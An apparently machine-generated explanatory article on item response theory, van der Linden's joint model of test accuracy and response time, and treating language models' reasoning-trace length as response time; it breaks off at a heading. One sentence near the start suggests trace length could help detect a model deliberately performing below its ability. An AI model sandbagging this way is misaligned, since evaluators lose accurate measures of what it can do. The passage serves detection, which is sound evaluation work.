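# Response times in testing and reasoning length as a measure of language model ability

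## Test scores, response times and reasoning tokens

Educational tests estimate what people know or can do from their answers to a set of questions. A paper test records which answers were right, and a computerized test also records how long each one took. Psychometricians (the statisticians of mental testing) have developed models that use both kinds of data. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before their final answer, and they write much more on some questions than on others. Researchers have begun to treat the length of this reasoning as a kind of response time when they estimate a model's ability.

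### From raw scores to item response theory

An item is one question or task in a test or benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. A test taker is the person or model that answers the items. The simplest summary of the answers is the raw score, the share of items answered correctly, which weights every item equally.

That throws away quite a lot. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, of which 60 are so easy that every current model gets them right and 20 are so hard that none does. All scores then fall between 60% and 80%. A model that scores 75% has solved 15 of the 20 items on which models differ, while one that scores 65% has solved only 5, though their scores look fairly similar. Real benchmarks also contain items that don't distinguish between models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models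 on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and dropped 1,685 (8%) because every generative model gave the same answer.

The share of test takers who fail an item is a poor measure of its difficulty because it depends on who took the item. If half of a group of strong models fail one item and half of a group of weak models fail another, the failure rates are equal, but the first item is harder. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) rejects failure rates for this reason.

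With item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, an analyst estimates the test takers and the items together. One common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

P(correct) = Φ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, which the analyst wants to know but can't observe directly. The item's difficulty, b, is measured on the same scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16. A test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty therefore has an even chance of getting it right.

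The remaining quantity, a, is the item's discrimination, which measures how steeply the chance of success rises around that even point. With a = 1, a test taker one unit below the item's difficulty is right 16% of the time and a test taker one unit above it is right 84% of the time. With a = 2, the figures are 2% and 98%. With a = 0.2, they are 42% and 58%, so a right answer is hardly any evidence of ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that discrimination matters most for test takers near the item's difficulty. Even a very discriminating item is of little use for measuring a test taker whose ability is far above its difficulty.

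The analyst estimates θ, a and b from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each test taker and a column for each item, by finding the values that would make that table most probable. The scale has no natural zero, because adding one unit to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, so analysts usually fix the average ability at 0 and the standard deviation at 1. Many replace Φ with a logistic curve, which has almost the same shape. For multiple-choice items, analysts often add a guessing parameter, which Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, define as the chance of a right answer from someone for whom the item is much too difficult.

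IRT is now a fairly standard tool for evaluating language models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treats prompts as items and safe responses as correct answers, so "ability" means a tendency to respond safely. Within each of the eight benchmarks, discrimination varied roughly tenfold between items, and statistical tests rejected the equal discrimination that a raw score assumes.

IRT needs many test takers, and while an exam board can have thousands of students, an AI evaluator has perhaps a hundred distinct models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this can make estimates of item parameters much less precise, so any further information about each answer is useful. In human testing, response time is an obvious candidate because the computer already records it. The best-known way of using it is psychometrician Wim van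 der Linden's hierarchical model, which links a model of accuracy to a model of time.

### Tokens, traces and effort settings

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters long and that 100 tokens are about 75 words. The model produces tokens one at a time, and each one takes another round of computation.

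Before its final answer, a reasoning model writes intermediate text called a reasoning trace. The trace length is the number of tokens in this text. In its guide for developers, OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. Developers who use these models through OpenAI's API cannot read the raw trace, but they receive the exact token count and pay for the tokens. Trace length can therefore be one of the few facts an outside evaluator has about how the model reached its answer.

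Developers can also influence how long a model reasons through a control called an effort setting. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them, and Google offers "thinking levels" from minimal to high. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide to the same control on the company's Claude models, describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At a lower setting, the model still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would at a higher one. Anthropic recalibrated the levels between two versions of its Sonnet model, so a setting such as "medium" produces a different amount of reasoning on the newer version.

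A token cap is a cruder control, because it cuts the reasoning off at a set limit whether or not the model has finished. OpenAI warns that a response can hit such a limit before any visible answer appears. The evaluator has then paid for the reasoning but has no answer to score.

A person who spends four minutes on an algebra problem has presumably done more work on it than a person who spends ten seconds, and a model that writes 8,000 tokens has performed more computation than the same model writing 500. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this comparison between response time and reasoning length in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, where they adapt the hierarchical model to language models. They add that a model largely determines how long it reasons, so trace length is part of its behaviour and not just a condition of the test. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025),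 a study of content moderation decisions, likewise treats reasoning tokens as a more direct counterpart to human response time than the measures available for earlier language models. It also cautions that a correlation between token counts and human times does not show that people and models solve the problem in the same way.

### Four comparisons between time and accuracy

When people ask whether longer answers tend to be better, "longer" might mean longer than another test taker's answer, longer than the same test taker's answer to a different item, longer than another attempt at the same item, or longer because someone asked for more care. Evidence on one of these doesn't settle the other three, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

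Whether people (or models) who spend more time than others also get more items right depends heavily on the test and on who takes it. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, describe the correlation between speed and accuracy across people as generally positive, meaning that quicker people are more often right. Results on educational tests look less uniform. van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, lists correlations between speed and ability ranging from −.65 on one test, where the abler test takers were much slower, to .30 on an accountancy exam, where they were somewhat faster.

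Across items, any link between longer response times and more frequent errors largely reflects the items themselves. Van der Linden compares two sums, one with two three-digit numbers and the other with the same two numbers plus a pair of two-digit ones. The longer sum takes everybody more time, but anyone who can do the shorter one will probably manage both. Often, though, items that take more time are also harder. Items can affect response times very strongly. When van der Linden took two unconnected college students from a large data set and compared their times on the same 15 items, the correlation was almost .9.

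Comparing one test taker's attempts at the same item removes the differences between items. This is hardly feasible with people, because they remember a question when they see it again. A language model does not remember earlier attempts unless the evaluator supplies them, so an evaluator can ask it the same question many times and get a different trace each time. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) uses 16 traces per question in this way. The comparison shows whether longer attempts at a question are right more or less often than shorter ones, and the question's difficulty cannot explain the result.

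For the last comparison, the experimenter tells the test taker to hurry or to take care and measures the effect on accuracy. This tests for the speed-accuracy tradeoff, which is the loss of accuracy when one test taker works faster on the same kind of item. Van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, stresses that the tradeoff holds within a person and that a population can show the opposite pattern. Everyone might lose accuracy by rushing while the fastest people are still the most accurate. In van der Linden's view, researchers can demonstrate the tradeoff only by making a test taker speed up or slow down, not by plotting different people's speeds against their abilities.

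Repeated attempts at one item don't serve as well as an instruction. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), a paper on how people decide when to stop gathering information, explains why. If an experimenter interrupts people at arbitrary moments, those who had longer have learned more and should choose better. If people choose when to stop, they may stop early because the answer has become clear, so the quick answers can be the more accurate ones. The paper cites experiments in which quick answers were more accurate under ordinary conditions, while the tradeoff between speed and accuracy appeared once people had an incentive to be fast. A reasoning model that ends its own trace is like the people who choose when to stop. A token cap is closer to the interruption, and a change of effort setting lies somewhere between the two, since the model still ends its own trace.

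### How the comparisons can conflict

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. One model makes four kinds of attempt, 100 of each, at a single effort setting.

| Item | Trace length (tokens) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 80% |
| Easy | 2,000 | 90% |
| Hard | 4,000 | 20% |
| Hard | 8,000 | 30% |

On each item, the longer attempts do better by ten percentage points, but when all 400 attempts are pooled, length looks harmful. Attempts of 2,000 tokens or fewer are right 85% of the time, and attempts of 4,000 or more are right 25% of the time. Correct answers average about 2,600 tokens and wrong ones about 5,100. The correlation between length and correctness is −0.46, but this doesn't mean that longer reasoning leads the model away from right answers. The long attempts do badly because the item that produces them is much harder.

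*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* corrects for differences between questions by subtracting each question's average reasoning length from the length of each attempt at it, doing the same for correctness, and correlating what remains. In the invented data, this changes the correlation from −0.46 to about +0.11.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Kievit and colleagues report a simulation in which it occurred in 1.67% of randomly generated tables. It is probably more common in benchmark data, because hard items tend to have both long traces and low accuracy, the pattern that produces the reversal.

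Suppose a second, weaker model writes twice as much on every item. On the easy item, its 2,000-token attempts are right 60% of the time and its 4,000-token attempts 70%. On the hard item, its 8,000-token attempts are right 5% of the time and its 16,000-token attempts 15%. It averages 7,500 tokens and 37.5% correct, against 3,750 tokens and 55% for the original model. Across the two models, greater length goes with lower accuracy, even though each model does better on each item when its attempts are longer. If the second model were equally wordy but more accurate than the original, greater length would go with higher accuracy across the two models, with no change in the original model's figures.

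These results don't show what would happen at a higher effort setting. The 8,000-token attempts at the hard item may do better because the extra reasoning catches errors, in which case asking for more reasoning should help. Or some attempts may happen upon a workable method and need 8,000 tokens to carry it out, while the others stop at 4,000 without one. In that case, a higher setting might mostly add tokens to attempts that fail anyway. The table fits both explanations equally well, and only an experiment that changes the setting could distinguish them.

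If trace length behaves enough like a response time, the statistics of human testing could carry over to reasoning models, though perhaps only for some of these comparisons. Trace length might then improve estimates of a model's ability and help evaluators recognize when a model has guessed, made little effort or deliberately performed below its ability.

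## The joint model of accuracy and response time

Most researchers who analyse answers and response times together start from the hierarchical model. Van der Linden set it out in a 2005 report for the Law School Admission Council and published a version in *Psychometrika* in 2007. It models accuracy without using response time, and response time without using ability. It links the two only at the population level, by allowing more able people to be faster or slower on average. This seems an odd way to treat two measurements of the same work, and earlier psychometricians had connected them much more directly.

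### The models it replaced

In 1987 the mathematical psychologist Edward Roskam proposed that what a person achieves on an item depends on mental speed multiplied by the time spent. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, and Roskam put this sum where an IRT model normally has ability alone:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + ln t − b)))

Here t is the time the test taker spent on the item, and θ and b are ability and difficulty as before. The odds of a right answer are then proportional to time. Someone with a 50% chance after 30 seconds has a 67% chance after a minute and a 91% chance after five minutes, and with enough time anyone's chance on any item approaches 100%. That may be tolerable for mental arithmetic, but a person who doesn't know a word won't learn its meaning by spending longer on the question. Van der Linden describes a later variant, by Wang and Hanson, in which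 the chance of success levels off at the value an ordinary IRT model would give.

David Thissen's model of 1983 goes in the other direction and puts ability into an equation for time. With s for the test taker's slowness, β for the time the item demands, μ for a general level and ε for random error, it is

ln t = μ + s + β − k(aθ − b) + ε

The term in brackets comes from the IRT model of accuracy, and k sets how strongly it affects response time. When k is positive, more able people finish sooner and harder items take longer. When k is negative, both effects reverse.

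Van der Linden's main criticism is that these models confuse one person's behaviour with patterns in a population. The 2005 report distinguishes three levels: a person whose pace changes, a person who works at one steady pace, and a population of people who each have their own steady pace. The speed-accuracy tradeoff belongs to the first. Roskam's equation is meant to describe a person taking a test at their chosen pace, yet it has the tradeoff built in. Once the person's pace is fixed, so is their accuracy, and the analyst only needs to estimate one number for pace and one for accuracy. Thissen's equation also describes one person, but it seems to be motivated by the idea that abler people tend to work faster, which, where true, is a fact about populations.

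Another objection to Roskam's version is that it treats time as if it were speed, although some items take everyone longer. It also implies that IRT models without time can never fit test data properly, but testing organizations have used such models successfully for decades.

The charge seems weaker against Thissen. If all items have the same discrimination, we can group the terms of Thissen's equation into the item's time intensity, μ + β + kb, and the person's speed, kaθ − s. Log time is then time intensity minus speed plus error, and speed correlates with ability, as in van der Linden's model. The two models differ when discrimination varies, because in Thissen's model ability then affects time more on some items than on others. Bacci, Fabbricatore and Iannario (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Jointly modelling Response Times and Item Position Effects*, treat both as members of one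 family that differ in how they link the two traits. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the link between ability and time belongs in the equation for each person's time or in the description of the population.

### The first level: one person and one item

For accuracy, van der Linden adds a guessing parameter c to the ordinary IRT formula with Φ, known as the normal-ogive model:

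P(correct) = c + (1 − c)Φ(a(θ − b))

The time model follows from a definition of speed. In physics, average speed is distance divided by time. Van der Linden replaces distance with the amount of labour that an item requires, so that speed is labour divided by time and time is labour divided by speed. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and the expected log time is β − τ, where β is the item's time intensity and τ is the test taker's speed. Actual times scatter around this value:

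ln T ~ Normal(β − τ, 1/α²)

The parameter α measures an item's precision. Among people of equal speed, the standard deviation of log time on the item is 1/α, so their times vary less when α is larger. The model uses log time because response times cannot fall below zero and usually have a long tail of slow answers, while their logarithms are more nearly symmetrical. Using logarithms also means that a given difference in speed changes the typical time on every item by the same percentage. Raising τ by 0.1, for example, shortens it by about 10%.

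If a test taker of average speed (τ = 0) has a median time of 60 seconds on an item, the item's time intensity is ln 60, or about 4.09. A somewhat faster test taker, with τ = 0.3, has a median time of 60 × exp(−0.3), or about 44 seconds. If this person's ability is 0.5 and the item has a = 1, b = 0 and no guessing, the chance of success is Φ(0.5), or 69%. If the item were multiple choice with c = 0.25, the chance would be 77%. The model doesn't use speed to calculate the chance of success or ability to calculate the median time.

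Van der Linden calls the framework "plug-and-play" because an analyst can replace these equations. The analyst can use an IRT model that allows partial credit, or a different distribution for the times, as long as each model has separate parameters for people and for items.

### The second level: populations of people and items

The second level describes how the parameters vary together. Each test taker has a pair of values, ability and speed, and van der Linden treats the pairs as draws from a joint normal distribution:

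(θ, τ) ~ Normal(mean (μ_θ, μ_τ), variances σ_θ² and σ_τ², covariance σ_θτ)

The model relates ability and speed only through their covariance. If it is positive, more able people tend to work faster, and if it is negative, they tend to work more slowly. Each item's five parameters (a, b, c, α and β) come from a second joint normal distribution. Its most interesting covariance is usually the one between difficulty and time intensity. Because a and α must be positive and c must lie between 0 and 1, van der Linden recommends transforming them if the normal distribution fits badly.

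Like the ability scale, the speed scale has no natural zero. Van der Linden therefore sets the average speed to zero, along with the usual IRT constraints on ability:

μ_θ = 0, σ_θ² = 1, μ_τ = 0

The variance of speed needs no such convention. Seconds already provide a unit, and stretching the speed scale would change the predicted times.

With both levels in place, the model can reproduce almost any pattern of observed scores and times. A correlation between scores and times may come from the people, the items or both, and the two sources can cancel out. Van der Linden lists correlations between difficulty and time intensity of .65 on an arithmetic test for the US armed forces, .51 on a test of Dutch as a foreign language, .30 on an accountancy exam and −.33 on the quantitative section of the GMAT, the admission test for business schools. The correlations between ability and speed also have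 no consistent sign. Van der Linden suggests that more able test takers manage their time better, speeding up when the time limit is tight and slowing down when it is generous. If so, the correlation depends partly on the time limit, and an estimate from one test shouldn't be applied to another with a different limit.

### Constant speed and conditional independence

Van der Linden's first major assumption is that a test taker works at one speed throughout the test, although they could work at other speeds. The 2009 paper describes ability as a function of speed, θ(τ), which falls as the person works faster. Each person settles on a point on this curve, depending on the instructions, the time limit and personal style, and the model estimates the "effective" speed and ability at that point. A high θ may therefore belong to a very able person or to a moderately able person who took great care.

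The assumption that each person works at a constant speed is plausible only when people have enough time to finish. It was fairly accurate in the accountancy exam, where candidates received the items in random order, so researchers could separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of its content. Candidates were slightly slower at the start, by at most 1.3 seconds on average, while the typical item took close to a minute.

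The second assumption, conditional independence, is stranger. Once ability and speed are known, the time a person spends on an item has no further bearing on whether the answer is right:

P(correct and time t | θ, τ) = P(correct | θ) × f(t | τ)

If the item in the example has α = 2, the test taker with the 44-second median has about a two-thirds chance of answering in 27 to 73 seconds. Under conditional independence, the chance of success is 69% whether the answer takes 27 seconds or 73. The chance that the answer is right and takes longer than 73 seconds is the product of the two separate chances, 0.16 × 0.69, or about 11%.

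Van der Linden concedes that this assumption may seem "daring", since the same person produces both the answer and the time. The argument for it is similar to the one for ordinary IRT, where answers to different items are independent once ability is known. If the accuracy and time models both fit, then θ and τ capture everything about the person that affects answers and times, so nothing remains that could make an answer and its time vary together when both are held constant. The correlations found in real data would then come from pooling people with different traits, or items with different features.

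Van der Linden calls this argument heuristic, and it has a gap, because two models can each fit their own data while their errors are correlated. A student who missed the lessons on fractions will probably be slow on the fractions items and wrong on them more often than θ predicts. A single ability and a single speed for the whole test can't account for this. Later researchers have found violations of conditional independence in many human tests.

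### How time sharpens an estimate of ability

Response time can improve an estimate of ability in this model, even though it has no direct effect on accuracy. A person's response times are used to estimate their speed, and if speed and ability are correlated in the population, speed is evidence about ability.

The size of the effect is easy to derive when both traits are standardized, with mean 0 and variance 1. Call their correlation ρ and consider the quantity θ − ρτ, which is what remains of ability after subtracting the part that speed predicts. Its covariance with τ is ρ − ρ × 1 = 0. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so this remainder has the same distribution whatever the person's speed. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ². Hence, for a person of known speed,

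mean of θ given τ = ρτ, and variance of θ given τ = 1 − ρ²

Before scoring any answers, the analyst can use speed, τ, to replace the prior distribution for ability, which has mean 0 and variance 1, with one that has mean ρτ and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between ability and speed. If speed is in log units, the analyst first divides τ by its standard deviation. A correlation of −0.5 reduces the variance as much as a correlation of 0.5, but it lowers the ability estimate for a fast worker instead of raising it.

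The answers then add their own information. In a normal approximation, precisions (inverse variances) add, so if the answers carry information I, the final variance is 1/(1/(1 − ρ²) + I) with response times and 1/(1 + I) without them. The times therefore add ρ²/(1 − ρ²) to the precision, however many answers there are. The table shows the effect if each item contributes 0.2 units of information and the times reveal speed perfectly.

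| Correlation of ability and speed | Variance of ability once speed is known | Worth of the times, in extra items | Standard error, 5 items | Standard error, 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| ±0.3 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| ±0.5 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| ±0.65 | 0.58 | 3.7 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

At a correlation of 0.3, all the response times on the test together add as much information about ability as half an item. Even at 0.65, the strongest correlation van der Linden lists, they add less than four items would. Each further answer adds to what the analyst knows about ability, but further times only refine an estimate of speed that is already precise. Ranger (2013), in *A Note on the Hierarchical Model for Responses and Response Times*, proved in general that response times increase the information in a test, but that their contribution has an upper bound.

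The same reasoning applies to items. If difficulty and time intensity correlate at .65, then knowing an item's time intensity removes about 42% of the prior variance in its difficulty. Van der Linden reports that response times substantially improved item parameter estimates from small samples of test takers. For language models, this may matter more than better ability estimates, because evaluators often have many items and few models.

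### Gains in practice

Van der Linden (2008) reports the most favourable result, in *Using response times for item selection in adaptive testing*. An adaptive test chooses each new item based on the answers so far, so a better early estimate of ability also leads to better-chosen items. In an example with an adaptive version of the law school admission test, van der Linden updated the prior distribution for ability after each response time and found a "substantial improvement" in the ability estimates.

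Reis Costa, Bolsinova and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Precision of Ability Estimates Using Time-On-Task Variables*, studied 18,970 students from 31 countries who took ten computer-based mathematics items in PISA 2012, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Reliability, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between students, was 0.73 with the answers alone and 0.77 with the hierarchical model. By the standard formula relating reliability to test length, adding two or three items to the ten should give about the same improvement. This gain is useful because the computer had collected the times anyway, but times should help most on short tests like this one.

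They also fitted a model in which ability can affect the time on particular items directly, in addition to its link with overall speed. This raised reliability to 0.80. *Improving precision of ability estimation* (2018) had introduced this extension because the standard model uses only a person's overall speed. An able student might answer the easy items quickly and spend the time saved on the hard ones. The student's average speed would be unremarkable, but the pattern of times would still be evidence of ability. The extension partly returns to Thissen's idea, with a separate link between ability and time for each item.

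These reliabilities are calculated from the fitted models, so their accuracy depends on the models' assumptions. *Enhancing measurement in adaptive learning systems* (Bolsinova, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test by examining ordinary use of Math Garden, an online arithmetic practice system for primary school children. It compares several ways of using response times with a model that uses only right and wrong answers. In simulations where children behaved exactly as each model assumed, the gains from using times were large. In the real data, the gains were modest at best, differed between areas of arithmetic and depended on how the system rewarded speed.

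Bacci and colleagues also describe the gains from joint models as "often modest", except for short tests and people of extreme ability. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2021), in *Accounting for individual differences in speed in the discretized signed residual time*, note that it is not uncommon for speed and ability to be nearly uncorrelated, and in those cases the standard hierarchical model gains almost nothing. The evidence suggests that an evaluator should expect a gain equivalent to a few extra items, and sometimes no gain.

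### When abler people take longer without being slower

Correlating scores with total times, without the model, can be misleading. Van der Linden, Scrams and Schnipke (1999), in *Using response-time constraints to control for differential speededness in computerized adaptive testing*, studied tests that put some people under more time pressure than others. On the adaptive arithmetic test for the US armed forces, the correlation between ability and speed was only .04, so able people worked at about the same pace as everyone else, but they spent substantially longer on the test.

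The explanation is that the computer gave harder items to abler people, and harder items took more time (difficulty and time intensity correlated at .65). To illustrate the possible size of the effect with invented figures, suppose that the difficulty of each person's items equals that person's ability, that difficulty has a standard deviation of 1, and that time intensity has a standard deviation of 0.5 log units. Someone one standard deviation above average in ability then gets items whose time intensity is 2 × 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.65 higher than that of the items given to someone one standard deviation below. At the same working speed, the abler person takes exp(0.65), or 1.9 times, as long.

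Total times alone would mislead an analyst into concluding that able people are slow or that taking longer produces better scores. The hierarchical model avoids this error by estimating each item's time intensity and subtracting it before estimating anyone's speed. In practice, able candidates can run out of time because they did well on the early items. Van der Linden and colleagues addressed this by predicting each person's times during the test and choosing the remaining items to fit within the limit.

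### Should speed affect an ability score?

The hierarchical model usually assigns different abilities to two people who give identical answers at different speeds. With a correlation of 0.5 and the 20-item test from the table, a person whose speed is one standard deviation above average scores a quarter of a standard deviation higher than an equally accurate person whose speed is one standard deviation below. On the five-item test, the gap is 0.57 standard deviations. Response times therefore change scores most on the tests where they are most helpful.

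The statistical defence of these adjusted estimates is that they are closer to the truth on average, provided the model is right. Van der Linden also argues that ignoring time, the usual practice, is not neutral. In the 2009 paper, he asks why two people with the same number of right answers should count as equal when one of them took much less time. Because of the speed-accuracy tradeoff, even a score that ignores time depends on how fast each person chose to work. Such scores rank people by ability only if everyone works at the same speed.

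Accuracy-only scores do have the flaw this second argument describes, but the hierarchical model doesn't repair it. Correcting for haste requires knowing how accurate the same person would have been at a slower pace, and the model doesn't estimate that. It relies instead on the correlation across people. If speed and ability are positively correlated, a slow worker loses points because other slow workers tend to be less able, even if this person is slow because of a disability or a habit of checking every answer. That penalty is hard to justify to a candidate whose university place depends on the result.

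Candidates might also exploit the rule. Where abler people tend to work more slowly, candidates who know this can raise their estimated ability by waiting before each answer, with no disadvantage until time runs short. Hurrying to exploit a positive correlation between speed and ability is less attractive because it will probably cause more mistakes.

One alternative is to make speed an explicit part of the score. Under the signed residual time rule, which Maris and van der Maas proposed in 2012, the remaining time is added to the score for a right answer and subtracted for a wrong one. With a 20-second limit, a right answer earns 15 points after 5 seconds and 5 points after 15 seconds, while a wrong answer at those times loses 15 and 5. Test-takers know the rule in advance, and fast mistakes lose them the most points. Math Garden uses this rule and shows children a pile of coins that shrinks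 as they think.

However, openness doesn't remove the problem of personal pace. Tijmstra and Bolsinova examined 3,099 users' answers to 31 multiplication items in Math Garden. A single common factor accounted for a third of the variation in times across items, compared with the 8 or 9% or so expected if everyone had responded to the rule in the same way. Some children were consistently quicker or slower than their ability explained, perhaps because they differ in how much risk they will take. Their scores partly measured this caution, so Tijmstra and Bolsinova added a separate speed parameter to correct for it.

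Whether speed belongs in the score depends on what the test is for. Fluency matters much more in reciting multiplication tables than in writing a proof. Reis Costa and colleagues warn that the extra information they extracted from response times "may not reflect the testing objective", and their ability estimates with and without times did not agree perfectly. But the countries' average scores barely changed, so this objection is weaker for surveys that report only on groups. An exam board can also use response times to estimate the difficulty of its items and then score each candidate on the answers alone.

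## How time relates to correctness in human test data

Human test data often violate conditional independence, under which a person who takes unusually long on an item is as likely as usual to get it right. Whether slow answers are more or less accurate than quick ones seems to depend mostly on how hard the item is and whether it calls for deliberate thought or a practised routine.

### Answers that take longer than expected

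To test the assumption, an analyst needs to know how slow an answer was for that person on that item. Raw time won't do, because 60 seconds may be quick for a slow worker on a long item and slow for a fast worker on a short one. The hierarchical model supplies an expected log time, β − τ, so the analyst subtracts this from the actual log time and multiplies by the item's precision:

z = α(ln t − (β − τ))

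The result, z, is the standardized residual time. In the earlier example, with a median time of 44 seconds and α = 2, an answer after 73 seconds has a z of about 1 and an answer after 27 seconds has a z of about −1. If z still predicts correctness once ability and speed are known, the data contain residual dependence, also called conditional dependence.

Bolsinova, Tijmstra and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Dependence between Response Time and Accuracy*, describe several models that allow for this, including one from Bolsinova's own earlier work in which residual time affects accuracy. Its full form lets z change both an item's easiness and its discrimination:

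P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aθ + d)))

d = d₀ + d₁z, and ln a = ln a₀ + a₁z

Here d is the item's easiness, the log-odds that a person of average ability gets it right. If d₁ is positive, slow answers are right more often than quick ones. If a₁ is negative, a slow answer is weaker evidence of ability than a quick one. Conditional independence is the special case where d₁ and a₁ are both zero.

Data from 1,000 students who took a business exam with 49 multiple-choice items show how large these effects can be. Colleges give the exam to graduating students to evaluate their programmes, not to grade individuals. Students had an hour and used 42 minutes on average, so most were not short of time. More than half of the items failed a test of conditional independence at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce two or three failures. The average estimates were d₀ = 0.17, d₁ = −0.21, a₀ =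 0.57 and a₁ = −0.27. An item with these values would give the following chances of success.

| Student's ability | Quick answer (z = −1) | Slow answer (z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 41% | 38% |
| Average | 59% | 49% |
| One standard deviation above average | 75% | 60% |

Slow answers are less often correct than quick ones at every level of ability, and their accuracy differs less between strong and weak students. The gap in accuracy between the top and bottom rows is 34 percentage points for quick answers and 21 for slow ones.

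The averages don't show, however, that the relationship reverses on hard items. An item's baseline easiness correlated −.75 with d₁, so slowness was most strongly associated with wrong answers on easy items. The expected d₁ is about −0.50 for an item one standard deviation easier than average and about 0.08 for one that is one standard deviation harder. On the hardest items, slow answers were clearly more likely to be right.

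Overall speed on this exam correlated only −.09 with ability, and −.02 after extreme times were removed, so the standard hierarchical model would have gained almost nothing from response times. The residual times were still related to correctness on many items, which the correlation between ability and speed does not show.

### Reading and problem solving

The relation between time and correctness also differs between kinds of task, much as it does between easy and hard items. In *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving is moderated*, Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) analysed data from 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 who took part in the German field test of PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills. Participants took the test at home on a notebook computer that an interviewer brought, with no overall time limit.

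The 49 reading tasks were fairly ordinary. In one, participants read a list of preschool rules and had to highlight the latest time children should arrive. The 18 problem-solving tasks required more planning. In a simulated job search, participants had to open a series of websites and bookmark the ones that required neither registration nor a fee. Each participant did only some of the tasks, so each task had between 113 and 191 answers.

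The analysis predicts the log-odds of success from the person's skill, the task's easiness and the time spent:

log-odds = β₀ + skill + easiness + β₁ × time

(Here β₁ is the effect of time, not time intensity.) Goldhammer and colleagues then let the effect of time vary between tasks and between people. In problem solving, more time was associated with success, especially on difficult tasks and among less skilled people. In reading, more time was associated with failure, especially on easy tasks and among skilled readers.

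One explanation of how response time relates to correctness distinguishes automatic from controlled processing. Automatic processes, such as recognizing a familiar word, are fast and take little effort, but people acquire them only by practising a task whose rules stay the same. Controlled processes are slow, need attention and proceed one step at a time. On a task that people can make automatic, the same practice produces both speed and accuracy, so a slow answer suggests that the person lacks the skill. On a task that nobody can make automatic, people have to plan, carry out and check a series of steps, and those who cut this short tend to fail.

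The theory also fits results within a single kind of task. Goldhammer and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Neubauer of figural reasoning, in which time and test score were uncorrelated overall, but the correlation was negative for easy items, zero for medium ones and positive for hard ones. *Validating test score interpretations using time information* (Engelhardt and Goldhammer, 2019) tested the theory more stringently, using data from a follow-up of the German PIAAC sample. If speed is a sign of ability because subskills have become automatic, then only the subskills a task uses should matter. In reading, the link between speed and ability depended on how well people could retrieve word meanings, but not on their perceptual speed. In a number-series test of reasoning, it depended on perceptual speed and not on retrieving word meanings.

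Neither result shows that a particular person would do better by slowing down. In the 2014 analysis, the time a person spends on a task reflects their general pace and the task's time intensity as well as any unusual delay. The negative effect in reading may therefore arise partly because good readers generally work faster. The business exam analysis removed general pace and time intensity first and still found that the effect of slowness changed with difficulty.

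In the main PIAAC survey, more proficient people typically received harder items, according to the OECD, which runs the survey. The adaptive armed forces test assigns items in a similar way. This pattern alone could make spending more time look beneficial. It cannot explain the results of the German field test, which assigned its sets of tasks at random.

### Mathematics tests

If time is valuable because it allows controlled processing, mathematics should resemble problem solving. Bacci and colleagues say it does, with abler respondents spending longer on each item and weaker ones answering quickly and less accurately. Their evidence comes from *Jointly exploring mathematics ability and speed in large-scale computer-based testing*, in which Bungaro, Desimoni and colleagues (2024) fitted a hierarchical model to data from 35,970 Italian students in grade 10 and found a correlation of −0.57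 between ability and speed. Harder items also took longer, with a correlation of 0.37 between difficulty and time intensity. Typical times ranged from 22 seconds on the quickest item to 172 on the slowest.

A correlation of −0.57 is strong for this literature. If it held for the short tests in the earlier table, response times would be worth about two and a half extra items. But the slower students may not have succeeded because they thought for longer. With other characteristics held constant, students with low marks from their previous school were 0.44 standard deviations lower in ability and 0.25 higher in speed, and students who had repeated a year showed a similar pattern. The national test had no consequences for the students who took it, and Bungaro and colleagues suggest that some of these students expected to fail and put in little effort. If so, part of the correlation comes from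 students who gave up, and it might be much weaker on an exam that mattered to them.

Anxiety can make students work either more slowly or more quickly. As students' anxiety rose from low to average, they slowed down, perhaps because worrying took up attention they needed for the mathematics. At high levels of anxiety they sped up again, as if they wanted the test to be over.

Bacci and colleagues' own data, from 308 psychology students who answered ten items from a statistics test, are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that more proficient students were faster, but in their published equation the estimated coefficient of −0.48 makes expected time rise with proficiency, which would agree with the results from the Italian schools. When they analysed women and men separately on fewer items, the coefficient was −0.41 for women and −0.03 for men, so the relation between ability and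 time may differ between groups even on a single test.

### Why slowness can help or hurt

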